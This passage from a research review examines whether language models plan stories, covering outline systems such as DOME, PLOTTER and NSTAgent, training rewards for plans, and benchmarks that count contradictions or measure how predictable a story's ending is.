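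That advantage did not always appear. In *Learning to Predict Explainable Plots for Neural Story Generation* (2019), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked annotators to score very short stories from six systems for fluency, coherence and relevance to the title. On one collection of stories, a network that wrote directly from the title averaged 5.86 out of 10, ahead of the systems of Yao and colleagues (5.44) and Fan and colleagues (4.84). On another, direct writing averaged 5.07 and scored below both. This time the differences in design may have put the outline systems at a disadvantage, because the direct writer used a newer type of network. Given the title "Fainting in the store", the system from *Plan-And-Write* produced a story in which the narrator keeps going to the store to buy a new bag and nobody faints.

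Chen and colleagues also built a system that writes a one-sentence outline and then the story. It beat direct writing on both collections, with averages of 6.25 and 6.17. They had trained its planner to imitate summaries of finished stories. When they left out that guidance, the stories matched human-written ones slightly less closely than stories written with no outline.

Rashkin and colleagues tested whether tracking which parts of an outline a story has already used helps a model write the story. Their system, PlotMachines, updates a memory of this after each paragraph. The outlines came from phrases in human-written stories, so human authors had already done much of the planning. When readers compared single paragraphs for their use of the outline, they preferred PlotMachines to plain GPT 72 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on how the paragraphs were chosen. They were about evenly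 split between PlotMachines and GROVER, a larger model without the memory. GROVER mentioned each outline point about twice as often as the human-written stories did. Readers of full stories thought GROVER used the outline more, but they preferred PlotMachines for narrative flow and the order of events. Counting how many outline points appear in a story is therefore a poor measure of how well the story carries out its plan.

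Later systems used large pretrained models and longer outlines. Re3 (2022), by Kevin Yang and colleagues, divides the work into planning, drafting, rewriting and editing. The same group's DOC (2023) adds a more detailed outline with several levels, and a controller that keeps the text close to it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement*, compared both with their own system, DOME, and with two plain models that they told to write as much as possible. Human readers ranked the results for 20 premises:

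| System | Average length in words | Average rank for plot coherence (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B, no outline | 496 | 4.80 |
| Llama 3 70B, no outline | 613 | 3.81 |
| Re3 | 3,802 | 2.53 |
| DOC | 3,905 | 2.43 |
| DOME | 7,114 | 1.44 |

The rankings for coherence and the four other qualities the readers judged all follow length exactly. The outlines may have improved the plots, but a reader could also put a 500-word story last simply because it has so little plot. These rankings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

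### Systems that revise the outline or keep notes

A fixed outline can't take account of what happens during drafting. If chapter 3 makes the lodger likeable, the plan for chapter 4 may no longer fit. DOME deals with this by writing a rough outline in five parts, then expanding each part into three detailed entries only after writing the previous part. It also records what has happened as a subject, action, object and chapter number, for example "daughter, finds, key, 4", and retrieves relevant records before writing each new passage. When Wang and colleagues removed the staged outlining, readers ranked the stories lower for coherence, but the average length also fell from 7,114 words to 1,472.

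Other systems plan explicitly and revise the plan before drafting begins. *Planning Beyond Text* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes PLOTTER, which plans a story as a graph of events linked by cause, foreshadowing and suspense. The system calls the model several times to look for problems such as a missing motive, and once more to propose changes. A program then rejects any change that would create a causal loop or leave an event disconnected from the beginning or the ending. In one example, a character called Elias went straight from a defeat to the climax. The system went back to a motif of missing people in the first scene and added an event in which his guilt about them turns into resolve.

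Gu and colleagues compared PLOTTER with ordinary plan-then-write on 50 premises. The scripts all had about 10,000 words, so length can't explain the result. With GPT-4.1 as both writer and judge, PLOTTER's scripts won on narrative 72 per cent of the time. With DeepSeek-R1 as the writer, they won 94 per cent of these comparisons but lost to Dramatron, another system that uses outlines, by 48 to 52. The results suggest that revising a plan can improve a story. Because all of these systems had a plan, the comparison doesn't show how well the models would have done without one.

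NSTAgent, from *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026), leaves the outline alone and updates a set of notes about the story. It begins by writing a premise and an outline $O$, with a title, a description and a target length for each chapter. Before chapter $t$, the model receives the user's prompt $p$, the whole outline and the current notes $s_{t-1}$, but none of the earlier chapters. It then produces the chapter $c_t$ and a list of changes to the notes, $\Delta_t$:

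$$(p,\; O,\; s_{t-1}) \;\longrightarrow\; (c_t,\; \Delta_t), \quad \text{then} \quad (s_{t-1},\; \Delta_t) \;\longrightarrow\; s_t$$

The first arrow is the language model at work with its tools, and the second is a fixed rule for updating the notes. The notes consist of character states, past events and future requirements. A character state includes where someone is, what they want, know and own, and how they are. Past events are those that the outline doesn't mention but that may matter later. Future requirements are things that the story has promised and not yet delivered, such as the answer to a question or the use of a planted clue. In each update, a new description of a character replaces the old one, and past events accumulate. For the future requirements, let $F_t$ be the list after chapter $t$, $A_t$ the requirements that the chapter adds and $R_t$ those that it fulfils:

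$$F_t = (F_{t-1} \cup A_t) \setminus R_t$$

A requirement therefore stays on the list until the model marks it as fulfilled.

While working on a chapter, the model can search the earlier ones or read them in full. It submits a draft, which a program sends back if the length is more than 20 per cent off target. The model can then edit passages in this chapter or earlier ones, but only to fix inconsistencies. Finally, it updates the notes once and moves on to the next chapter. In the story of the ferryman's house, it might add "the revolver in the desk must matter" after chapter 1, record that the daughter knows where the key is after chapter 4, and cross off the revolver after chapter 10.

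Keeping a list of requirements can turn improvisation into planning partway through a story. Suppose the model improvises a revolver in a desk in chapter 1, then lists it as something the story must use. From chapter 2 onward, it can plan by choosing events because they lead to the revolver's use, even though it didn't plan the revolver. The saved notes show when the model added each requirement, so they are better evidence of planning than the story is.

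Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with four other methods on stories of about 10,000 words. In one, the model wrote the whole story in a single call without a separate outline. In another, it used the same outline as NSTAgent but kept only a summary, which it rewrote after each chapter. The others were DOME and StoryWriter, a system in which several agents plan events and compress the story so far. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored writing quality out of 10. The token counts, which include reasoning, are for stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

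| Method | Quality with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Quality with GPT-5.6 Luna | Output tokens per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no separate outline | 8.71 | 9.23 | 32,500 |
| DOME | 4.87 | 6.95 | 580,400 |
| StoryWriter | 7.35 | 8.41 | 91,200 |
| Outline and running summary | 8.95 | 9.23 | 252,200 |
| NSTAgent | 9.00 | 9.26 | 159,100 |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the outline and summary did not change the quality score, but the stories contradicted themselves less often. DOME, which readers had ranked first in 2024, scored far below stories written in a single call. The size of that gap is uncertain because DOME's prompts may not suit newer models and the judge was a language model. The comparison also favoured single-call stories, because it counted only those of roughly the right length. Only 21 per cent of DeepSeek's first attempts met that condition, compared with 74 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

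For longer stories, Wan and Chen compared only NSTAgent and the running summary, since the other methods could not reliably reach the target length. At 100,000 words, NSTAgent scored 9.20 and the running summary 8.96 with DeepSeek; with GPT-5.6 Luna, they scored 9.24 and 9.06. NSTAgent's stories also had 23 to 39 per cent fewer contradictions near the end. Both methods used the same outline, so the gain came from keeping better notes and being able to consult the earlier text. At 20,000 words, removing the notes from NSTAgent lowered quality from 9.14 to 9.05, and removing the tools for searching and correcting earlier chapters lowered it to 8.98. Without the notes, the model left more plot threads unresolved, which suggests that the list of requirements helped it resolve them.

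### Planning in the reasoning text

A reasoning model can do plan-then-write in a single call by sketching the plot before it writes chapter 1. Researchers have started to train models to do this well, which is hard because nobody can grade a story plan as simply right or wrong.

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, get around this by using chapters that human authors have already written. A reasoning model plans the next chapter of a real book, and a second model, the story generator, writes the chapter from that plan. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses the same task and lists the reasoning model's inputs: a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one.

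The reward depends on how much the plan helps the generator to predict the chapter that the author actually wrote. Let $x$ be the information about the story and $y$ the true next chapter, with $n$ tokens. The generator's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts the chapter better, is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

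As a percentage, the improvement from a plan $\hat{p}$ is

$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, \hat{p})}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

If the plan reduces the perplexity from 20 to 19, for example, the improvement is 5 per cent. Gurung and Lapata call the method Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement. They used it to train Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on recently published books. Expert judges strongly preferred the resulting chapters to those from the baselines.

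A model can't earn this reward by writing a plan that merely sounds impressive to a judge. But the plan is rewarded for any information that makes the true chapter easier to predict. For example, it could earn some reward by reminding the generator that the lodger walks with a limp, if the true chapter mentions the limp again. The synopsis also tells the model roughly what happens in the chapter, so the task tests planning within a chapter more than choosing an ending and preparing for it across a book.

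*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards the use of a plan. Its model writes several responses to a request. A judge compares the text of each response with another from the same batch, and the response gains 2 points if it wins or loses 2 if it doesn't. A long piece loses 5 points if it has no plan, and a short piece loses 5 if it has one. Long pieces that are too short and short pieces that are too long also lose points. The judge never sees the plan, so the plan's quality affects the reward only through the text. The 5-point rule only checks whether a plan is present, and no part of the reward directly checks whether the text follows it.

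Training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. In the same comparison, LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to write more in one call, scored 80.3 overall and did worst in literature and art, at 76.1. Because WritingBench also covers areas such as business and legal writing, the overall scores are weak evidence of how well the models plan stories.

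Wei and colleagues also report that the larger models learned to tell which tasks call for a plan, and describe this as an emergent ability. It's not very surprising that they learned this, since the training labelled each task as long or short and penalised the wrong choice. The smallest model's accuracy at choosing when to plan fell from 65 to 57 per cent, yet its WritingBench score rose from 63.1 to 73.7. The training evidently improved its writing in some way other than teaching it when to plan.

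To test whether a finished story follows the plan in the reasoning text, a researcher could adapt a method from Fan and colleagues, who asked people to match three stories to their premises. People could match stories to plans instead, especially if all the plans were for the same premise, so that names and settings didn't reveal the answer. But a match shows only that the story and the plan agree. The model might have written the same story without the plan, perhaps because both follow a stock plot.

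Editing the plan is a better test. Suppose the reasoning text ends with "the daughter shoots the lodger", and a researcher changes this to "the daughter drowns the lodger" before the model starts chapter 1. If the new story has a loose plank on the jetty in chapter 1 and no revolver, the plan shaped the preparation as well as the ending. If chapter 1 still describes the desk at length and the daughter simply pushes the lodger into the river in chapter 10, the model followed the plan only when it wrote the ending. None of the studies of reasoning and training described above edited the plan in this way, so they don't show how closely the stories depended on their plans.

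### What an improvement from an outline proves

An outline could improve a story even if the model was already planning without one. Outlines bring extra computation, repeated reminders of the facts and, in many systems, advice from people about how stories should go, and any of these could help. The obvious explanation, that the model had no adequate plan without the outline, may well have been true of the networks of 2018.

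It is easy to underestimate how much extra computation outlining uses. In Wan and Chen's tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method with an outline and summary used nearly eight times as many output tokens as a single call. With that many tokens, a model without an outline could have written nearly eight stories and submitted the best, or revised one story repeatedly. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of tokens and let the model without an outline use them for drafts. It would also match the length of the final stories, as Gu and colleagues did.

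More computation doesn't always help. DOME used the most tokens in Wan and Chen's comparison and scored the lowest. In PLOTTER, going from one round of revision to three raised token use from 135,000 to 523,000 per script and made the wording more varied and less repetitive. Five rounds used 1,257,000 tokens, and the scripts were worse on the same measures than after one round. These measures concern wording rather than plot, but the results make it unlikely that token use alone explains every gain.

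Training for length can also do some of what an outline does. In *Storyteller* (2025), GPT-4o compared each system's stories with stories it had written itself in a single call, with a score of 50 meaning a draw. A later version of DOC that also used GPT-4o scored 49.7 for coherence, even though its stories were about seven times as long as the single-call ones. LongWriter-glm4-9b, a much smaller model that wrote about 5,200 words in one go without an outline, scored 68.3. The Storyteller system, which plans each chapter as a series of small events, scored 72.8. By GPT-4o's judgments, having an outline did not separate the good systems from the bad ones.

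Reminders are harder to separate from planning, because an outline covers both earlier and later chapters. By chapter 8 of the ferryman's story, the outline reminds the model that the revolver is in the desk, which helps it stay consistent. It also includes the daughter's later use of the revolver, which the model can prepare for. A researcher could replace the outline with a running summary of only the chapters already written. If the stories were just as good, the benefit came from memory. If they stayed consistent but their endings got worse, knowledge of the later chapters probably mattered. In Wan and Chen's experiment, the writer with a running summary also had the full outline, so this control remains to be run. DOME's ablation came closer by keeping the memory and removing the dynamic outline, but that version still had a fixed storyline, and its stories were about a fifth as long.

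Some systems are judged partly by the same storytelling advice that is built into them. DOME's prompt explains a five-stage theory of plot, from exposition to resolution, and readers ranked the stories on how fully they covered those stages, among other qualities. Gu and colleagues cite Robert McKee's screenwriting manual as a basis for both PLOTTER's critics and the criteria the judge applied to the scripts. We should expect these systems to do well by such standards. A fairer comparison would give the same advice to the writer without an outline, or use judges who have their own ideas about stories.

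*Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) describes a test that came closer to this. Three professional writers read 30 pairs of stories. One story in each pair came from GPT-4.1 alone, and the other came from a system that also used GPT-4.1 but planned how the characters' traits would develop. The writers praised the plain stories for "better pacing that holds the tension" and said the planned ones could feel "bogged down by overwriting". A plan full of character details may encourage a model to use all of them.

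Another useful control is to give the writer an outline made for a different story, with the same length and general shape, that took as many tokens to produce. If these stories were as coherent as stories written from their own outlines, the gain would come from having some outline to follow, not from having thought about the particular premise. Relevance to the premise would need a separate score, since a story might follow the borrowed outline and abandon its premise. A scrambled outline, with the right events in the wrong order, would be a more specific test because it keeps the facts but removes most of the path to the ending.

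In a test loosely related to this control, Fan and colleagues measured the probability their model assigned to each human-written story given its real premise and given each of nine random ones. This shows how strongly the model's predictions depend on the premise, but not how good a story it would write from the wrong one. None of the outline experiments described here gave a writer another story's outline, and none compared writing with and without an outline under the same token budget.

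The lack of improvement in the quality of GPT-5.6 Luna's stories is just as hard to interpret. The model may plan well enough at 10,000 words that a separate outline adds nothing, or the judge may miss the difference an outline makes. The single-call stories also can't be assumed to be unplanned, because Wan and Chen ran the models in their default reasoning mode. GPT-5.6 Luna may have written an outline before starting the story, in which case the experiment compared two ways of using one.

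## Counting contradictions across a long story

Researchers can score a long story by counting its contradictions, and programs now do the counting. Whether an outline makes a story better is partly a matter of taste, but almost any reader would call it a mistake if a heroine's eyes were blue in chapter 2 and green in chapter 7. The count is weaker evidence about planning than it may seem, because a writer can avoid most contradictions just by remembering what is already on the page.

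### The first automatic scores

Early automatic scores for stories came from fields like translation. BLEU, for example, measures how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference text written by a person. This makes some sense for translation, where good answers resemble one another, but a good story may not resemble the reference at all. *UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020) gives an example that begins with Jack at a bar. In the human version, he finds a phone and returns it. A sensible alternative, in which he drinks too much, passes out and loses a hundred dollars, got a BLEU score of 0.14. A muddled one, in which he starts drinking after the bartender has told him to leave, scored higher, at 0.20.

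Guan and Huang's own scorer, UNION, needs no reference. They damaged human-written stories by repeating phrases, swapping in wrong words or sentences, shuffling the order, and adding or removing words like "not". They then trained a small language model to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The score is the model's estimated probability that a story is an undamaged original. UNION gave 1.00 to the sensible story about Jack and 0.00 to the muddled one.

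UNION did less well in a broader test. *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared several scorers, including UNION, with human ratings of 2,000 machine-written stories and found correlations below 0.5. Most scorers could spot unrelated words and repeated sentences, but not contradictions or events in the wrong order.

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) tested 72 automatic measures on HANNA, a collection of 1,056 stories by people and ten computer systems. Three people rated each story. For individual stories, a simple count of repeated phrases best matched the coherence ratings, with a correlation of 0.38. When the paper compared the average scores of whole systems, the best correlation was 0.88, so the measures were more useful for ranking systems than for judging a single story. The human ratings of coherence had a reliability of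 only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect, which limits how closely any measure could have matched them.

Counting repetition worked as well as it did because the models of the time often got stuck in loops, but it does not detect contradictions in a fluent ten-chapter story.

### How ConStory-Bench counts errors

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, look for the contradictions themselves. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of these, 751 give only a minimal plot. The others ask the model to continue an opening, expand an outline, or fill in the story between a given beginning and ending. The benchmark sorts errors into five classes with 19 subtypes:

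| Class | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | Conflicting dates, conflicting durations, people in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | Contradictory memories, impossible knowledge, unexplained changes in skill, forgotten abilities |
| World-building and setting | Broken rules of the world, broken social norms, changing geography |
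| Factual detail | Changes in appearance, names or quantities |
| Narrative and style | Unexplained shifts in viewpoint, tone or style |

The checker uses o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. For each class, it extracts passages that might conflict with others, then compares them in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it produces a standard report with both quotations, their positions, the type of error and an explanation. A person can then check the finding by comparing the quotations, without rereading the story. In one story, a box of donated books has a label dated 1983, but a character later recalls that her grandmother donated them while she was in middle school, in the late 1970s.

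Longer stories give a model more chances to make mistakes, so the main score is a density. If model $m$ makes $e_{m,i}$ errors in story $i$, which has $w_{m,i}$ words, its consistency error density (CED) for that story is

$$\mathrm{CED}_{m,i} = \frac{e_{m,i}}{w_{m,i}/10{,}000}$$

and the model's score is the average over all its stories. GPT-5 with reasoning and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story. But GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and GPT-4o's only 1,241, so their densities are roughly

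$$\frac{0.09}{0.905} \approx 0.10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.09}{0.1241} \approx 0.73$$

The published scores are 0.113 and 0.711. They differ slightly because Li and colleagues calculated a density for each story before averaging, and because 0.09 is rounded.

Even this correction may favour short stories. A story seven times as long has about seven times as many statements, but about fifty times as many pairs of statements that could conflict. GPT-4o also never wrote more than 3,000 words, so its results are a poor test of consistency across a long story.

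A second score, Group Relative Rank, is meant to give credit for length. It ranks the models' stories for each prompt by $w/(1+e)$, where $w$ is the number of words and $e$ the number of errors. An 8,000-word story with one error therefore ties with a 4,000-word story with none. This rather overcorrects, since a model can improve its rank by writing more, even if it makes errors at a higher rate.

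### The ranking and the outline systems

GPT-5 had the lowest density by a wide margin, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came next at about 0.3. These are some of the other results:

| System | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.537 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 |
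| SuperWriter | 6,036 | 0.38 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.033 |

SuperWriter and the outline system DOME, which both write in several steps, did no better than the best models writing directly. However, Li and colleagues did not run the same model with and without an outline, so the gap may come from the underlying models.

Wan and Chen did hold the model fixed, using a modified version of the same benchmark. For GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words, adding an outline and a running summary reduced contradictions from 7.96 to 6.65 per 10,000 words. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they fell only from 9.29 to 9.17. DOME produced more contradictions than a single call with both models, at 11.42 and 16.77 respectively, so an outline evidently doesn't guarantee a consistent story.

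### Where the errors fall

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, though much more predictably for some models than others. The correlation between length and errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For six of the seven subtypes of contradiction analysed in detail, the original fact came on average 20 to 24 per cent of the way through the story, and the contradiction at 34 to 49 per cent. Geography had the widest average gap, at 31 per cent of the story, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. The seventh subtype was confusion about viewpoint, where the two passages were less than 5 per cent of the story apart.

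These positions are surprisingly early. If contradictions linked random pairs of passages, the first passage would come on average a third of the way through the story and the second two thirds. Models may introduce fewer new facts as a story goes on, or the checker may read the later chapters less thoroughly. The published averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Contradictions also tended to occur where the writing model was less certain. The measure here was entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many:

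$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

In two Qwen models, the average entropy of passages with errors was 12 and 19 per cent higher than the average for the whole text. Li and colleagues suggest using high entropy as a signal to stop and check. But names, ages and dates are hard to predict even when they are right, and many contradictions involve these details. It would be better to compare the passages with errors to consistent passages that contain similar details.

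### How accurate is the count?

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker reported 622 errors, 550 of them planted, so it found 55 per cent of the planted errors and 88 per cent of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found only between 14 and 17 per cent (the paper gives both figures). They are a weak human baseline, though, because they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days.

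Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones, and the number found depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. They noticed that the benchmark's released code counts subtypes rather than individual errors, so a character whose eyes change colour five times adds only one to the total. Counting the same way, they got a density of 5.43 for GPT-5.6 Luna writing in a single call, nearly fifty times the published score for GPT-5, an older model. The newer model probably isn't fifty times worse, so densities from different versions of the test shouldn't be compared.

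Some of those extra reports are false alarms. Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of harmless statements into stories, and the judge reported six of them as contradictions of the type they were testing for. But instructions can make a judge miss real errors. In one trial, the instructions referred to a marker that was missing from the story. When Wan and Chen added the marker, the judge reported nearly three times as many contradictions, with about the same accuracy.

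When the judge read whole stories by an early version of Wan and Chen's system, the density of contradictions appeared to fall from 1.47 at 20,000 words to 0.50 at 100,000, probably because the judge listed a smaller share of them in longer stories. Wan and Chen therefore asked it to report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still checking that passage against everything earlier. It then caught 119 of 120 planted contradictions, some with about 100,000 words between the two conflicting statements. The planted contradictions were blunt, so the result doesn't show how well the judge finds subtle ones.

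An earlier test, *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025), suggests that subtle errors are much harder to detect. The researchers planted plot holes in human-written stories, mostly fairy tales and legends. They had a model pick a fact from the first act and rewrite the story as if that fact were false, then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. People checked that the result was inconsistent. On stories averaging 731 words, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly judged whether there was an error 76 per cent of the time, the same as a group of English students. On stories averaging 2,703 words, the best result was 61 per cent, and most models did little better than chance. Models often mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction.

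Sclar and colleagues also ran their best detector on fairy tales that models had retold in a modern setting. It flagged 14 per cent of the human originals and between 27 and 53 per cent of the retellings. Some of those flags must be false alarms, but the originals provide a baseline, which ConStory-Bench lacks. The models in this study are now old, and current ones would probably do better at both writing and detection.

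### A perfect score without a plan

Even an exact count would mostly measure memory. Sclar and colleagues define a continuity error formally: if $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of statements that are true in the story, a statement $\phi$ is an error when the others imply that it is false,

$$\mathcal{F} \setminus \{\phi\} \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\phi$$

Nothing in this definition refers to a later goal.

Suppose the writer of the ferryman's story rereads every page before writing each new sentence, but never thinks about what comes next. The lodger's eyes stay brown and the key stays on its hook. In chapter 10, the lodger catches a cold and moves out. The story contains no contradictions, so it could get a perfect score for consistency, as long as the checker doesn't count the unused revolver. A vague writer can avoid contradictions even more easily, because a lodger with no age, eye colour or home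 town leaves few details to contradict.

Conversely, a writer may plan the shooting from the first page and still forget whether the lodger is 34 or 43. A checker might even count a carefully prepared surprise as an error, such as when a ferryman reported drowned in chapter 1 comes home alive in chapter 9. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such twists from mistakes.

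In Wan and Chen's experiments, the rate of contradictions changed with the memory method while the outline stayed the same. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate for the running-summary method rose from 6.65 contradictions per 10,000 words in the shortest stories to 9.37 near the end of the longest. The rate for NSTAgent, which keeps structured notes, rose only from 6.83 to 7.22. In one story written from summaries, a Dr. Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. The summary later gives the year as "approximately 1963", though the plot had not changed, and by chapter 38 her date of birth is 6 February 1963.

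### Loose ends and effects without causes

Two of the 19 subtypes have more to do with planning. An abandoned plot element is something important that the story introduces and never uses, such as a revolver that stays in its drawer to the end. An effect without a cause is an event that the story never sets up, as when the daughter produces a revolver that nobody has mentioned.

The main results of ConStory-Bench don't separate these errors from wrong dates and other timeline problems, but Wan and Chen report them individually. These are the numbers per 10,000 words in stories of about that length:

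| Method | Abandoned elements, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Abandoned elements, GPT-5.6 Luna | Effects without causes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Effects without causes, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Outline and running summary | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| NSTAgent | 0.33 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

If these two counts measured planning well, stories with an outline should do clearly better, and they don't. The differences are small and the judge is unreliable, so noise may be hiding a real benefit, and the single-call stories may also have been planned. NSTAgent's notes did seem to help DeepSeek abandon fewer story elements. In 20,000-word stories, abandoned elements rose from 0.53 to 0.84 without the notes, but only to 0.62 without the tools for searching and correcting earlier chapters.

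A writer with a good memory can avoid both errors while improvising, by resolving open plot threads when the chance comes up, so a low error count doesn't show that the writer had a plan.

A high count is more informative, because we would expect some errors from a writer who chose the ending too late. Suppose chapter 1 says that the ferryman sold his revolver, and in chapter 10 the daughter takes it from his desk. The model may have lost track of the sale, or it may not have planned a shooting until chapter 10, when the story needed a gun. A writer who planned the shooting from the start would have had a reason to leave the revolver unsold. Abandoned elements can similarly be left over from a plan that the model made and then lost.

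Sclar and colleagues found an error in a model's summary that is hard to attribute to a lost fact, because the model's input included the whole tale. In the original, a dragon is in the middle of a year-long sleep when his brothers wake him, and he then chases the prince. The summary left out the waking, which the chase depends on, so the dragon was asleep and then suddenly chasing someone.

There is only weak evidence that fixed endings lead to more errors of this kind. They might, because the model can't change the ending to suit what it has written. GPT-5's error density was highest when the prompt fixed both the beginning and the ending, at 0.188, compared with 0.11 for open prompts. But most other models did worst on open prompts.

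A researcher could test a particular contradiction by returning to the point just before it, restating the contradicted fact, and having the model continue the story several times. If the daughter now reaches for a kitchen knife and the scene still works, the model probably just failed to track the sale of the gun. If she keeps finding guns in implausible places, the earlier part of the story probably never set up a shooting.

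## Measuring setups, payoffs and endings

Endings test planning more directly than consistency does, because the ending is the most obvious goal for a storyteller to plan toward. If the daughter shoots the lodger in chapter 10, a researcher can search the first nine chapters for passages that made the shooting possible or likely, but there are no comparable passages to search for when a character's eye colour stays consistent.

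Researchers have measured how easily a reader can guess a story's ending, where its main turning points fall, and whether its setups pay off. Most of these scores are hard to interpret as evidence of planning, because a model can score high or low with or without a plan.

### Guessing the ending a hundred times

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measure how hard an ending is to guess. Their method, 100-Endings, moves through a story sentence by sentence, skipping very short sentences, from the point where 10 per cent of the text is visible to the point where 99 per cent is. At each position, a language model (Qwen3-32B) reads the story so far and describes how it will end. It does this 100 times independently, with the sampling set to give varied guesses. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each guess with the real remainder of the story and answers yes or no. The share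 of guesses that miss is the no-rate. If $m_{ij}$ is 1 when guess $j$ at position $i$ misses and 0 when it matches, then

$$\text{no-rate}(i) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} m_{ij}$$

A story's mean no-rate is the average over all positions, and its late-stage no-rate is the average over positions where at least 80 per cent of the text is visible. Retention is the share of each local peak that remains at the lowest of the next ten positions. A story that raises a question and answers it immediately has low retention.

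Here is an invented curve for a short version of the ferryman's story, with only five positions:

| Story visible | Latest event | Guesses that miss | No-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | The lodger sees the revolver in the desk | 96 | 0.96 |
| 40% | The daughter learns where the key hangs | 90 | 0.90 |
| 60% | The lodger threatens her mother | 70 | 0.70 |
| 80% | The daughter takes the key | 35 | 0.35 |
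| 95% | She faces him with the revolver | 9 | 0.09 |

The mean no-rate is 0.60 and the late-stage no-rate is 0.22.

Real curves can look very different. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a husband walks a female guest home while his wife stays in with a cold. The no-rate rises once the two are alone, and 45 of the 100 guesses are still wrong with 91 per cent of the story visible. In a story by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a film star hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. About 64 per cent of the way through, the owner invites him into the back room for tea, and the no-rate drops to 0.29 and then stays flat.

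A match can be quite loose. In their published prompt, Sui and colleagues instruct the judge to accept a guess if similar events happen or the emotional arc is the same, though they describe the judge's standard as strict.

### Magazine fiction, amateurs and models

Sui and colleagues compared literary short stories from *The New Yorker* with stories from two amateur collections and by ten language models. The models were the top ten on EQ-Bench, a leaderboard that scored their stories higher than the magazine's.

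| Stories | Number | Mean no-rate | Late-stage no-rate | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur, curated) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
| StoryStar (amateur, uncurated) | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
| Top ten models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |

In the last fifth of a *New Yorker* story, an average of 61 per cent of guesses are still wrong, compared with 22 per cent for the models' stories. But the magazine's stories average 3,365 words and the models' only 1,367, and guesses may be more likely to be wrong in a longer story.

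Length doesn't explain the difference in mean no-rate, since the models still score about 0.10 to 0.12 below *The New Yorker* after a statistical adjustment for length. Length matters more for the late-stage no-rate. Among stories of roughly 1,100 to 1,800 words, that rate is 0.325 for the magazine and 0.222 for the models, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. Among stories of more than about 3,100 words, it is 0.687 and 0.307, though only five of the models' stories were that long. The magazine's rate is higher in every length band, but a good part of the gap in the table comes from comparing long human stories with short model ones.

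Genre seems to matter less. It accounts for under 3 per cent of the variation in mean no-rate among *The New Yorker*'s stories. Romance was the only genre with enough stories to compare, and the magazine's averaged 0.746 while the models' averaged 0.564.

The check against human readers was small. Five humanities scholars rated the tension in six model-written stories, and their ratings tended to rise with the no-rate (rank correlation 0.66), but with six stories the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.50 to 1.00. Three of the scholars also judged 600 of the guessed endings. Pairs of them agreed 70.5 per cent of the time, and where they agreed, the judge model gave the same answer 68.3 per cent of the time. In the later parts of stories, the scholars agreed with one another more often but the judge did worse, which casts some doubt on the late-stage figures in particular.

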